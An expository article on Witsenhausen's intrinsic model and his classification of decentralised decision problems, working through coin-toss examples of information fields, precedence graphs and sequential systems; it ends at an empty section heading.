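# Information structures in decentralised decision problems: Witsenhausen's classification of sequential, classical and quasiclassical systems

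## Decisions by several people or devices with different information

In many organisations and machines, several people or devices make decisions that together produce one result, and none of them sees everything the others see. Control theorists call such a system decentralised. Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, give the example of a large power grid, where the decision centre at each generator has only local measurements but its settings can affect the whole grid. The difficulty of finding good decision rules for such a system depends largely on its *information structure*, which is what each decision maker can observe, including anything that reveals the others' decisions. Between 1971 and 1975 Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist at Bell Laboratories, developed a general way of writing down these problems and classified them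 by information structure.

The encyclopedia entry *Information Structures, the Witsenhausen Counterexample, and Communicating Using Actions* gives a simple example in which two controllers act on an inverted pendulum, one after the other, to bring it as close to the centre as possible. The first controller measures the position exactly but has little energy, while the second has unlimited energy but measures the position with noise.

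Rules for this pair are hard to choose because the second controller does not have the first one's measurement, and because the first push moves the pendulum and so changes what the second controller will measure. With the first measurement, the second controller could calculate where the first push had left the pendulum and correct the remaining error. A first push that does little to centre the pendulum may still be useful if it leaves the pendulum in a position that the second controller can identify despite the noise.

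A perfect link between the two controllers would remove both difficulties, but real links have delays and noise and cost money to run. Witsenhausen (1968) pointed this out in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, with space missions, air traffic and high-speed ground transport in mind. He added that a single controller with limited memory can have the same trouble, because it may forget what it knew earlier. The theory therefore defines a *decision maker* as a person or device that makes a single decision, so a person who decides at two times counts as two decision makers. Forgetting then needs no separate treatment, because the later decision maker lacks information that the earlier one had.

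### States of nature and policies

Suppose someone tosses two coins, X and Y. The *state of nature*, written ω, is everything random that no decision maker controls. Here it has four values, HH, HT, TH and TT, where the first letter is the face of X. Decision maker A sees coin X and must choose 0 or 1.

If X lands heads and A chooses 1, that choice is a decision. A *policy* is a rule that fixes A's decision for everything A might observe, such as "1 on heads, 0 on tails". A's four possible policies are this one, its reverse, always 0, and always 1. A designer has to choose the rules before the coins land, and so compares policies rather than individual decisions. With several decision makers, the designer compares *policy profiles*, which contain one policy for each of them.

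### Information as a partition

A sees only X, so A cannot distinguish HH from HT, or TH from TT. A's information therefore divides the four states into two cells, {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. Such a division, in which every state lies in exactly one cell, is called a *partition*. Someone who sees both coins has four cells of one state each, and someone who sees neither has one cell containing all four states.

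A policy must prescribe the same decision for every outcome in a cell, because the decision maker cannot tell those outcomes apart. With two possible decisions, someone who sees neither coin has 2 policies, someone who sees only X has 4, and someone who sees both has 2⁴ = 16.

One partition is *finer* than another if each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other, so two equal partitions count as finer than each other. Seeing both coins gives a finer partition than seeing X alone. For many pairs of partitions, such as those given by seeing X and seeing Y, neither is finer than the other. Someone who learns only whether the coins match has the cells {HH, TT} and {HT, TH}, and this partition is neither finer nor coarser than A's. If A and this person pool what they know, the overlaps of their cells are the four single states, so together they know both coins.

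Witsenhausen described information through events instead of cells. An event is a set of states, and A can settle an event if A's observation always reveals whether it has happened. Someone who sees X can settle four events: "X is heads", "X is tails", the event that contains every state, and the empty event. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020) sets out the finite case in detail. The events that a decision maker can settle form a *field*, a collection that contains the set of all states and all complements and unions of its members. Its smallest non-empty members are the cells of the partition, and every other non-empty member is a union of cells. In a finite problem, the partition and the field therefore determine each other, and a finer partition corresponds to a larger field.

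If the state of nature includes a temperature that can take any real value, information should be described by a *σ-field*, a field that also contains the union of any countable sequence of its members. Probability theory needs these unions because its rules add up the probabilities of infinite sequences of disjoint events. On an infinite set, the cells of a σ-field may not determine which events belong to it. For example, the countable subsets of the real line and their complements form a σ-field. Its cells are single points, as they are for an exact thermometer, but it does not contain the event "below 20 degrees". Partitions are enough for the coins, but with infinite sets one must specify the events themselves.

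### Expected cost, common or conflicting

Once every decision maker has a policy, each state of nature determines their decisions and therefore the cost. The *expected cost* of the policy profile is the average of these costs, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Mahajan and colleagues work through an example with three states, ω1, ω2 and ω3. The first decision maker chooses up or down and can tell only whether the state is ω1. The second chooses left or right and can tell only whether it is ω3. The costs are as follows.

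| Decisions | ω1 (probability 0.3) | ω2 (probability 0.3) | ω3 (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, left | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| up, right | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| down, left | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| down, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the best policy profile, the first decision maker chooses up in ω1 and down otherwise, while the second chooses left in ω3 and right otherwise. The costs in the three states are then 0, 1 and 0, and the expected cost is 0.3. Without any information, their best choice would be "up, left" every time, with an expected cost of 1.3. The costs 0, 1 and 0 are also the lowest entries in the three columns, so the pair does as well with divided information as a single person who knew the state exactly.

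The smallest achievable expected loss can depend on who observes what. Suppose A sees coin X and B sees coin Y, both coins are fair and independent, and each person chooses 0 or 1. They lose one unit unless their decisions differ when both coins show heads (HH) and agree in the other three states. If both always choose 0, they fail only in HH, so the expected loss is 1/4. No pair of policies does better. To succeed in HT, TH and TT, A's decision on heads must equal B's on tails, which must equal A's on tails, which must equal B's on heads, so the two decisions also agree in HH and they fail there. If B could see both coins, the expected loss would drop to zero, since A could always choose 0 and B could choose 1 only in HH.

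In both examples the decision makers bear the same cost. A problem in which all decision makers minimise the same expected cost is a *common-cost problem*. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, distinguishes it from a game, in which each decision maker has its own preferences. He also notes that the decision makers must agree on the probabilities, since otherwise "the expected cost" has no single meaning. Many authors call a common-cost problem a team problem, after the economists' definition of a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) traces this definition to Marschak and Radner's 1972 book. Witsenhausen used "team" more narrowly, for a class defined by observations alone. As Heymann and colleagues stress, his model contains no preferences, so a common-cost problem and a game between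 opponents can have the same information structure and fall into the same class.

### Static and dynamic problems

So far the coins alone have determined what everyone sees. Such problems are *static*, meaning that nobody's observation depends on anybody's decision. In a *dynamic* problem, at least one decision maker observes something that another's decision can change, as with the pendulum.

A small change to the coin example shows the difference. A still sees X, but B now sees only A's decision and has to name the face of X. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and each choice of 1 by A carries a penalty of 1/4. If A always chooses 0, B has to guess, and the expected penalty is 1/2. If A chooses 1 on heads and 0 on tails, B can infer the face of X from A's decision and is always right. A then chooses 1 half the time, so the expected penalty is 1/8. Choosing 1 on heads reduces the expected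 penalty only because B observes A's decision.

Carpentier (2014), in *Dual Effect in Stochastic Optimization*, distinguishes two effects of such a decision, one on the cost and one on the information available to somebody else. Because of the second effect, B's partition of the states of nature depends on A's policy, which is part of what the designer is trying to choose. When B sees a 1, the possible states are HH and HT if A follows the coin, but TH and TT if A follows it in reverse. If A always chooses 0, B never sees a 1. Witsenhausen therefore partitioned a larger set, in which each member combines a state of nature with one decision for every decision maker. On that set B's information is fixed in advance and consists only of whether A chose 0 or 1.

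### From game trees to Witsenhausen's model

The question of how to represent what players know came from game theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described games move by move in the 1940s, and in 1953 Harold Kuhn represented such games as trees. Play starts at the root and follows the branches. At each branching point, a player or chance makes a move, and an *information set* groups the branching points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. The tree fixes the order of moves first, and information is then added to it. Heymann and colleagues point out the drawback that when two players move at the same time, whoever draws the tree must decide arbitrarily which to put first.

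Economists had meanwhile begun to study groups whose members have different information but no conflicting aims. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, presented the team as a particularly simple form of organisation and a first step towards a general theory of organisations. Roy Radner's 1959 paper, *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, describes the central problem of the theory as deciding which information the members should gather and which rules they should follow once they have it. In 1962 Radner proved a theorem about static problems with smooth, convex costs, which Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues call seminal. Varaiya surveyed the field in 1972 and found only two applied papers that were regularly cited, one on airline reservations and the other on a sales organisation.

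Control engineers usually assumed that all actions taken at one time are based on the same data, and that data once available stay available. Witsenhausen called this the classical information pattern. Engineers knew that under this pattern, for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, they needed to consider only linear control laws (plus a constant). In 1968 Witsenhausen examined whether this result holds without the classical pattern, and found a problem with just two decisions in which a nonlinear law does better than any linear one. Four years later, Varaiya still used the word "perverse" when discussing the result.

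After that, the field needed a theory of information structures that assumed neither the classical pattern nor a fixed order of decisions. Witsenhausen provided one in "On information structures, feedback and causality", published in the *SIAM Journal on Control* in May 1971. He reversed Kuhn's procedure by first specifying what each decision maker can observe and then deriving any order of decisions from that. As Varaiya explains in a footnote, what A observes may then depend on B's decision while B's decision depends on A's, which makes it unclear whether the system has any outcome. Witsenhausen therefore asked under what conditions every policy profile leads to exactly one outcome. According to Heymann and colleagues, he proved that a property he named causality is sufficient, and he also gave an example of a system that lacks this property but still always has exactly one outcome. In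 many complex practical systems, according to *Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited* (2022), the order in which agents act is random and depends on what others have already done.

A second paper of 1971, "Separation of estimation and control for discrete time systems", examined why nonclassical patterns can make an optimal control problem so hard. Caltech's *Information patterns* (2009), a page of course notes, still lists it as further reading. In 1972 Yu-Chi Ho and K. C. Chu identified a family of dynamic problems in which linear laws remain optimal. Witsenhausen's "The intrinsic model for discrete stochastic control: some open problems" (1975) returned to the general model and discussed the problems that remained unsolved within it. Some of these have been hard to solve. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) describes the derivation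 of optimality conditions for Witsenhausen's general discrete-time model as still open, and attributes the difficulty of such problems to the information pattern.

To apply the theory to a problem, an analyst first specifies the states of nature, the possible decisions and what each decision maker can observe. The analyst then looks for an order in which the decisions can be made. If no single order fits every case, the analyst has to check that each policy profile still produces exactly one outcome. Finally, the analyst compares what the decision makers know to find the class of the problem, which narrows the choice of solution method.

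## Writing a problem in Witsenhausen's intrinsic model

Witsenhausen's *intrinsic model* consists of a finite set of decision makers, a set of states of nature, a set of possible decisions for each decision maker, and a description of what each can observe. It has no clock or sensors. An example with two coins and three decision makers is enough to show how the parts fit together.

### Configurations and information fields

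X and Y are the results of two fair coins tossed independently, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Decision makers A, B and C choose a, b and c, each either 0 or 1. A sees X, B sees Y, and C sees X and A's decision.

The set of states of nature, Ω, again has the members HH, HT, TH and TT. Everything random belongs in ω, even a disturbance that occurs late in the process. Teneketzis explains in *On Information Structures and Nonsequential Stochastic Control* that this loses no generality, because nature can draw all the random values at the start and pass each one to the system when it is needed.

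Each decision maker k has a decision set U_k with at least two members. A *configuration* combines a state of nature with one decision for every decision maker, so for N decision makers the set of all configurations is the product

H = Ω × U₁ × … × U_N.

The example has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 configurations. One is (HT, 1, 0, 1), in which X shows heads, Y shows tails, A and C choose 1, and B chooses 0. The set H includes every combination, whether or not sensible policies would lead to it.

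The *information field* of decision maker k, written J_k, is the collection of events in H that k can determine to be true or false before deciding. If Ω or a decision set is infinite, Ω and each decision set have their own σ-fields. The product σ-field on H is then the smallest σ-field that contains every event about ω alone or about a single decision, and J_k must be a subfield of it. In the coin example, every set of configurations is an event, and each information field corresponds to a partition of the 32 configurations.

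| Decision maker | Observes | Cells | Configurations in each cell | Events in the field | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| B | Y | 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| C | X and a | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

A policy γ_k is now a function from configurations to decisions, and it must be *measurable* with respect to J_k. This means that for every event D in the σ-field on U_k, the configurations at which γ_k prescribes a decision in D form an event in J_k. For the coins, this only requires a policy to give the same decision throughout each cell. Of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) functions from the 32 configurations to {0, 1}, only four are policies for A. With two possible decisions, each policy corresponds to exactly one event in the field, the event on which it prescribes 1, so the last two columns agree. There are 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 policy profiles.

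### The closed-loop equations

Given a policy profile and a state of nature ω, the decisions u = (u₁, …, u_N) have to satisfy

u_k = γ_k(ω, u) for every k at once.

These are the *closed-loop equations*. Suppose that A copies X, B chooses the opposite of Y, and C chooses 1 only if X and a are both 1. The equations are then a = X, b = 1 − Y and c = X·a. If both coins show heads, only one of the eight candidates for (a, b, c) satisfies all three equations, namely (1, 0, 1). The only solution is (1, 1, 1) for HT, (0, 0, 0) for TH and (0, 1, 0) for TT. Only four of the 32 configurations can therefore occur under this profile.

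In this example, one can calculate a and then c, but the equations don't specify an order. For some information structures, the equations have no solution or more than one.

C's policy must also cover the case X = 1 and a = 0, although that case cannot arise when A copies X. Under each of A's four policies, two of C's four cells cannot occur, so C's decisions there have no effect. The 256 profiles therefore produce only 64 different maps from the state of nature to the three decisions.

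This becomes an optimisation problem once each state has a probability and each configuration has a cost. If the cost is a + b + c, the profile above costs 2, 3, 0 and 1 in the states HH, HT, TH and TT, and its expected cost is 1.5. *Common Knowledge and Sequential Team Problems* (Nayyar and Teneketzis, 2019) states the general task as finding a profile that reaches the greatest lower bound of the expected cost, either exactly or to within a margin ε. The margin matters when decision sets are infinite, because there may then be no profile that reaches the bound. Teneketzis's version also has a *design constraint set*, which lists the profiles that the designer may use. This set could, for example, require identical devices to follow identical rules.

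### How observations turn into fields

Engineers usually describe information by means of sensors. Decision maker k receives a reading y_k = h_k(ω, u) and applies a rule u_k = g_k(y_k). Substituting the first equation into the second gives

u_k = g_k(h_k(ω, u)),

in which the reading no longer appears. The right-hand side is a function of the configuration, and it can serve as γ_k. The sensor matters only because it limits which functions γ_k are possible, and the field J_k expresses that limit completely. Teneketzis accordingly describes the measurability condition as a replacement for the observation equations.

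The field that an observation function induces contains, for each measurable set of readings, the set of configurations that produce a reading in it. In a finite problem, this groups configurations into cells by their reading. If C's display shows X and a separately, the cells are the four in the table. A display of 2X + a gives the same four cells, because its values 0, 1, 2 and 3 identify the same four cases. A display of X + a gives only three cells, with 8, 16 and 8 configurations, because the reading is 1 both when X = 1 and a = 0 and when X = 0 and a = 1. C then has 8 policies instead of 16.

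Mahajan and Yüksel (2010), in *Measure and cost dependent properties of information structures*, describe a one-to-one correspondence between the model with observations and the model with fields. This correspondence ignores the labels on the readings, as the two displays show. Infinite sets require some care. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) states the equivalence for standard Borel spaces, which include the real line and all countable sets.

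A bargaining example shows what measurability adds when a decision set is infinite. One person offers a share between 0 and 1, and a second person sees the exact offer and accepts or rejects it. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, point out that the second person could follow the rule of accepting exactly the offers in some set S. If S is too irregular, the probability of acceptance and the expected payoff may be undefined. Giving the second person the Borel σ-field, the smallest σ-field on the line that contains all intervals, excludes such rules. An analyst who cares only about the worst case needs no probabilities and can allow every set S.

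The model omits time as well as sensors. The index k names a decision maker and need not indicate a date, and Teneketzis calls the result a "snapshot" of the whole system. Witsenhausen had a practical reason for omitting time. When the order of decisions is not fixed, it may be impossible to tell from a device's data which decisions have already been made. A model that required a date for every decision could not represent such a device.

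### One person who decides twice

Suppose that A and C are the same woman. She sees coin X and chooses a, and later she chooses c while remembering both the coin and her first choice. C's field represents what she remembers, so C has four cells. C would have two cells if she remembered only her choice, and one if she remembered nothing. Nayyar and Teneketzis remark that the analysis is the same whether or not some of the decision makers are physically the same person.

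Entering her as one decision maker with the combined decision (a, c) would violate *absence of self-information*, the condition that a decision maker's field never separates two configurations that differ only in that decision maker's own decision. What she knows when she makes one part of the combined decision depends on the other part. To see why the model needs this condition, suppose that A could observe a before choosing it. The policy "choose the opposite of what you observe" would give the equation a = 1 − a, which has no solution, while "choose what you observe" would give a = a, which has two solutions.

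Witsenhausen noted that this property must hold if the closed-loop equations always have exactly one solution, and Heymann and colleagues supplied the proof he had left out. Later presentations, including *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025), include the property in the definition of the model. This is more convenient when writing down a new problem, because it catches a common mistake before any equations have to be solved.

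By the same procedure, two people who each decide in three periods become six decision makers, who can be labelled by person and period. If person p remembers all earlier observations, p's fields grow from one period to the next, so J_(p,t−1) ⊂ J_(p,t).

### Translating a control system

Control engineers often describe a system by a state that evolves as x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, u_t, w_{t+1}), where u_t is the control and w_{t+1} is a random disturbance. The book chapter *Dual Effect for Multi-Agent Stochastic Input-Output Systems* translates this description into the intrinsic model by assigning one decision maker to each time and collecting the initial state and all disturbances in ω = (x₀, w₁, …, w_T). The states are then functions of ω and the earlier decisions, so the model does not need to include them separately.

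For instance, let x_t be the water level in a tank, u_t the amount that a controller adds, and w_{t+1} a random inflow, so that x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_{t+1}. Repeated substitution gives

x₁ = x₀ + u₀ + w₁,

x₂ = x₀ + u₀ + u₁ + w₁ + w₂.

The gauge reading at time 2 is therefore a function of the state of nature and the decisions u₀ and u₁. A controller that has only this reading cannot distinguish configurations that give the same x₂. If it also has a log of earlier readings, it cannot distinguish configurations that give the same x₀, x₁ and x₂. If the gauge is inaccurate, one adds the measurement errors to ω. If there are several control stations, one includes a decision maker for each station at each time. The costs incurred at different times add up to a single function of the configuration.

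Mahajan and Yüksel regard the state-space and intrinsic forms as equivalent and choose between them by purpose. The state-space form is easier to use for a particular application, while the intrinsic form makes it easier to see how one decision depends on another.

### Translating a game tree

The coin problem also has a tree, which starts with a chance move that has four branches, after which A, B and C move in turn. A has 4 branching points, B has 8 and C has 16, and the tree has 32 end points, one for each configuration. C's branching points form four information sets of four points each. Each point leads to two end points, so each information set leads to eight, which form one cell of C's field. The cells of A and B come from their information sets in the same way. If B moves before A, the tree changes but all the cells stay the same.

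Not every tree gives each participant exactly one turn. Where a branch skips a participant, the translation can give that person a decision that has no effect, as Teneketzis does for participants who sometimes do not act. The person's field must then show whether their turn has come.

The intrinsic model can represent some problems that Kuhn's trees exclude. *Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2024) gives the example of an absent-minded driver who passes two junctions and cannot tell them apart. Turning at the first leads to a bad neighbourhood (worth 0), turning at the second leads home (worth 4), and never turning leads to an expensive hotel (worth 1). Kuhn's trees exclude this problem because a single play would pass through the same information set twice. The paper instead uses two decision makers, called P and Q here, and a state of nature that determines which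 of them is at the first junction. P acts in six of the eight configurations, either because P comes first or because Q came first and drove on. In the other two, Q came first and turned. P learns only whether to act, so P's field has two cells.

These fields alone do not reproduce the driver's problem, because they allow P and Q to follow different rules. If both orders are equally likely, "P drives on, Q turns" leads home half the time and has an average payoff of 2, whereas a driver who applies one rule at both junctions gets at most 1 without randomising. A faithful model must also restrict the permitted profiles to those in which P and Q follow the same rule.

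### Grouping decision makers into players

The intrinsic model contains no preferences, so it must be extended to describe a game. Heymann and colleagues extend it to a *game in product form* by dividing the decision makers among players and giving each player a preference over probability distributions on the set of configurations. This preference usually comes from a payoff and the player's beliefs about ω, which may differ between players. A common-cost problem is the special case in which one player is assigned all the decision makers and minimises the expected cost. Heymann and colleagues propose this form as an alternative to the game tree, and use it to prove a version of Kuhn's theorem on randomised strategies that allows continuous decision sets.

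One of their examples has three players and four decision makers. Don Juan telephones one of two former lovers, Q and R, and proposes marriage. If she refuses, he may telephone the other. He counts as two decision makers, one who chooses whom to call first (two options) and one who chooses whom to call next or stops (three options). Q and R each choose yes or no, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 configurations. The first decision maker knows nothing. The second knows who received the first call and what she answered, so he has four cells of six configurations. Q knows whether her telephone has rung but not whether hers was the first call, so she has one cell of 16 configurations and one of 8, as does R. The grouping into players shows whose interests each decision serves, and the fields show what was known when it was made. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book also distinguished agents from players,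 but, as Heymann and colleagues observe, it started from the agents' choices, whereas Witsenhausen started from their information.

### What the model leaves out

An information field specifies only which configurations an agent can distinguish, not how the agent gets the data. C might learn A's decision through a cable, from a messenger, or by watching its effects, and the field is the same as long as these methods separate the same configurations. The model therefore omits the price of a sensor, unless the analyst includes it in the cost function, and the possibility that a sensor reports too late to be useful.

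Witsenhausen also assumed a finite number of decision makers, known in advance. If the number of decisions is random but has a known upper limit, one can include the maximum number of decision makers and give the unneeded ones choices that have no effect. This method fails without such a limit. Heymann and colleagues drop the finiteness assumption from the definition and find no formal difficulty in doing so. Their 2024 slides include a continuous-time model with one decision maker for every moment. Witsenhausen's results for finitely many decision makers do not automatically carry over to such models.

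### Six versions of the coin problem

Changing what A, B and C observe gives other information structures on the same 32 configurations. The problem worked out above is version 2.

| Version | A sees | B sees | C sees | Cells (A, B, C) | Policy profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | nothing | 2, 2, 1 | 32 |
| 2 | X | Y | X, a | 2, 2, 4 | 256 |
| 3 | X | X, Y | X, Y, a, b | 2, 4, 16 | 4,194,304 |
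| 4 | X | a | Y | 2, 2, 2 | 64 |
| 5 | X, and b if X = 1 | X, and a if X = 0 | nothing | 3, 3, 1 | 128 |
| 6 | b | a | nothing | 2, 2, 1 | 32 |

In version 5 the coin determines who sees whose decision. A's observation can be written as the pair (X, X·b), whose second entry is b when X = 1 and 0 when X = 0. A therefore has three cells. The cell "X = 0" contains 16 configurations, and the cells "X = 1 and b = 0" and "X = 1 and b = 1" contain 8 each. B's observation is (X, (1 − X)·a), which divides the configurations in the same way, with the two values of X exchanged and a in place of b.

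Version 6 has the same numbers of cells and policy profiles as version 1, but A observes only B's decision and B observes only A's. Both information fields satisfy absence of self-information, so they are valid in the model, even though neither A nor B could decide first.

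## Finding who depends on whom and whether a fixed order exists

A mutual dependence like the one between A and B in version 6 is harder to spot in a larger problem, so an analyst needs a procedure. For each decision maker, the analyst first lists everyone whose decision can change what that decision maker observes. These are the decision maker's *predecessors*, and their relation to the decision maker is called *precedence*. The analyst then draws an arrow from each predecessor to the decision maker. The decisions have a fixed order exactly when the resulting graph has no cycle.

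### Finding the predecessors

For any group S of decision makers, let F(S) be the collection of events that depend only on the state of nature and the decisions of the members of S. F(∅) contains the events that depend only on the state of nature. If J_k ⊂ F(S), the state of nature and the decisions of S determine what k observes, and S is *sufficient* for k. Several groups may be sufficient for the same decision maker. In version 2, C sees X and a, so {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C} are all sufficient for C. Heymann and colleagues define k's set of predecessors, P_k, as the intersection of all groups sufficient for k, so P_C = {A}.

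For this to be the smallest sufficient group, the intersection of two sufficient groups must itself be sufficient. Suppose S and T are both sufficient for k, and h and h′ are two configurations with the same state of nature and the same decisions by everyone who belongs to both groups. Consider a third configuration with that state of nature, in which the members of S decide as in h and everyone else decides as in h′. It agrees with h on S, so k cannot distinguish it from h. It also agrees with h′ on T, because each member of T is either outside S or in both groups, where h and h′ agree, so k cannot distinguish it from h′ either. Therefore k cannot distinguish h from h′, and the intersection of S and T is sufficient. With infinite sets, the same argument applies to each event in J_k separately.

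The argument relies on the third configuration being in H, which contains every combination of decisions. If H contained only the configurations with a = b, then {A} and {B} would each be sufficient for someone who sees a, but their intersection, the empty group, would not be sufficient.

Changing one decision at a time reveals the predecessors. Decision maker j is a predecessor of k exactly when k can distinguish some pair of configurations that differ only in j's decision. In version 5, the configurations (HH, 0, 0, 0) and (HH, 0, 1, 0) differ only in b, and A can tell them apart because X = 1. B is therefore a predecessor of A, even though A learns nothing about b when X = 0.

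A predecessor's decision may affect an observation without being readable from it. Suppose that C's display shows only whether a and b are equal. Changing either decision changes the display, so A and B are both predecessors of C, but C cannot work out a or b from the display alone. Heymann and colleagues therefore distinguish precedence from a stronger relation, in which k's information includes j's decision itself. They also observe that every predecessor can signal, since its decision can influence the information someone else acts on.

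The formula for an observation may include a decision that doesn't affect the observation. If a display shows a·b + a·(1 − b), it always shows a, so B is not a predecessor. *Dual Effect for Multi-Agent Stochastic Input-Output Systems* therefore defines the predecessors as the smallest group whose decisions, together with ω, determine the observation.

Policies don't affect who depends on whom or whether a fixed order exists. In version 2, A remains a predecessor of C even if A follows the policy "always 0", so that C's observation of a never varies.

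### Looking for cycles

The graph for version 1 has no arrows. Version 2 has one arrow, from A to C, and version 4 has one from A to B. In version 3, arrows lead from A and from B to C. In versions 5 and 6, one arrow leads from A to B and another from B to A.

Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, drew similar graphs for linear problems. In their model, member i of a team receives the information

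z_i = H_i ξ + Σ_j D_ij u_j,

where the vector ξ contains everything random and H_i and D_ij are known matrices. Member j's decision affects i's information directly if D_ij is not zero. Ho and Chu's word "precedent" is broader than "predecessor" as used here, since j is also a precedent of i if its influence reaches i through a chain of other members. Their diagram omits the direct arrow from j to i when such a chain exists.

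A *cycle* is a path of arrows that returns to its starting point. Ho and Chu's results require that there be no cycles of any length, including cycles of length one, where a member observes its own decision. They assumed only that no two members affect each other, meaning that if D_ij is not zero, then D_ji is zero. Rotkowitz (2008), in *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality*, showed that this assumption is too weak. It still allows member 1 to affect what member 2 observes, member 2 to affect what member 3 observes, and member 3 to affect what member 1 observes.

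A cycle of length one represents self-information, which the intrinsic model excludes. *Two Players Game Theory with Information* (De Lara and Heymann, 2016) states this condition as the requirement that no decision maker be its own predecessor. An analyst drawing the graph for a new problem should look for these loops first.

Merging the members of a longer cycle into one decision maker does not remove the circular dependence. Rotkowitz considers linear problems in which every controller on a cycle has access to all the information on it, so one could treat them as a single controller with a combined decision. This controller's observations then depend on its own decision, so the merger replaces the longer cycle with a self-loop.

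The Don Juan example also contains cycles. The decision maker who places the first call has no predecessors. Whether Q's telephone rings can depend on either call, so both of Don Juan's decision makers are predecessors of Q. If Q receives the first call, the second caller learns her answer, so Q is also a predecessor of the second caller. The second caller and Q therefore form a cycle, as do the second caller and R. The calls and answers happen in sequence each time the story plays out, but Q sometimes answers before the decision about the second call and sometimes after it.

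### Monic systems, static teams and sequential systems

The number of decision makers and the precedence graph settle three of Witsenhausen's classes.

A *monic system* has one decision maker, so N = 1.

A *static team* is a system in which nobody has a predecessor:

J_k ⊂ F(∅) for every k.

A *sequential system* is one whose decision makers can be listed in an order k₁, …, k_N such that

J_(k_i) ⊂ F({k₁, …, k_(i−1)}) for every i.

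The first decision maker in the list thus observes at most the state of nature, and each later one observes at most the state of nature and earlier decisions. Without self-information, every monic system is a static team, and every static team is sequential in any order.

Witsenhausen also used the term "static team" for part of a system. Heymann and colleagues point out that the decision makers without predecessors form the largest static team in any system. In version 2, this team is A and B.

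Ho and Chu note that the members of a static team may observe and act at different times, as long as no decision affects another member's information. In the tank example, by contrast, every gauge reading can depend on earlier additions of water but not on later ones, so the system is sequential in the order of time. *Dual Effect for Multi-Agent Stochastic Input-Output Systems* shows that this remains true if the gauge is inaccurate or the controller forgets earlier readings.

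With two decision makers and no self-information, there are four possible graphs: no arrows, one arrow in either direction, or both arrows. De Lara and Heymann illustrate them with standard problems from economics. An insurance company cannot observe whether a customer plays with matches, so the customer is not a predecessor of the company, and the company can come first. In a model of education as a signal, a worker knows his own ability and chooses how much education to get, while an employer sees only the education, so the worker comes first. If the worker's information also depended on the employer's decision, there would be arrows in both directions and no fixed order.

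### Why a system without cycles has an order

In a sequential system, every arrow leads from an earlier decision maker to a later one. A path of arrows therefore cannot return to its starting point, so the graph has no cycle.

Now suppose the graph has no cycle. Then at least one decision maker has no predecessors. If everyone had one, we could start with any decision maker and keep stepping back from each to a predecessor. Because there are finitely many decision makers, this walk would eventually reach someone twice, and the arrows between the two visits would form a cycle.

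If the graph has no cycle, at least one decision maker has no predecessors and can go first in the order. Deleting that decision maker leaves a graph that also has no cycle, so it too has a decision maker without predecessors, who goes second. Repeating this step places everyone. The resulting order makes the system sequential, because each decision maker comes after all of its predecessors.

It is often quicker to delete all the decision makers who have no predecessors in a single round. In version 4, the first round removes A and C and the second removes B. Heymann and colleagues call a system that separates into such layers hierarchical. If some decision makers remain and each has a predecessor among them, the graph contains a cycle and the system is not sequential. In the Don Juan example, this happens after the first round, which removes only the first caller.

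The method requires a finite number of decision makers. If there were infinitely many, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and decision maker n observed the decision of decision maker n + 1, the graph would have no cycle, but nobody could go first because everyone would have a predecessor.

### When several orders fit

A graph without cycles often allows more than one order. In version 1, all six orders are possible. In version 2, A must come before C, but B can go anywhere, so A–B–C, A–C–B and B–A–C are all possible. In version 3, C must come last, which leaves two orders. A graph fixes the order completely only if each decision maker is a predecessor of the next.

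Nayyar and Teneketzis also note that more than one order may be valid. They choose one and relabel the decision makers 1, 2, 3 and so on, which loses no generality if the argument works with any valid order. But the choice can matter when a later test compares what successive decision makers know.

In version 3, A sees X, B sees both coins, and C sees both coins and both decisions. In the order A–B–C, each decision maker knows everything that the earlier ones observed. The test for a classical system requires that this hold in some order, so version 3 passes. The order B–A–C lacks this property, because A comes after B but does not know Y. An analyst who tested only that order would wrongly conclude that version 3 is not classical.

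### Subsystems

A *subsystem* is a group S whose members' observations depend only on the state of nature and on decisions made within the group:

J_k ⊂ F(S) for every k in S.

In the graph, no arrow enters a subsystem S from outside. In version 2, {A, C} is a subsystem because C observes only X and A's decision. {B, C} is not, because it leaves out A, whose decision C observes. The closed-loop equations of a subsystem contain no outside decisions, so one can study them separately.

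The union of two subsystems S and T is also a subsystem, because the predecessors of anyone in S are in S, and likewise for T. The intersection is a subsystem too, because the predecessors of a decision maker in both groups must be in both groups. For example, suppose a firm's headquarters sets a budget without observing its two branches, and each branch sees the budget and its own customers. Headquarters forms a subsystem with either branch. The intersection of these two subsystems is headquarters alone, and their union is the whole firm. Heymann and colleagues call a system with this form parallel coordinated.

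The empty group and the group of all decision makers also meet the definition. A *topology* is a collection of subsets that includes the empty set, the whole set, and all unions and finite intersections of its members. *Universal Decision Models* (Mahadevan, 2021) explains that Witsenhausen used the topology of subsystems to describe how the parts of a decision problem depend on one another.

Because intersections of subsystems are subsystems, every group lies in a smallest subsystem, which it is said to *generate*. To find it, one starts with the group and repeatedly adds the predecessors of its members until there is nobody new to add. In version 3, C generates the whole system and A generates only {A}.

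Witsenhausen proved in 1975 that every subsystem of a static team is a static team and every subsystem of a sequential system is sequential. This is because leaving out the other decision makers removes arrows from the graph and cannot create a cycle.

### What the topology reveals about the order

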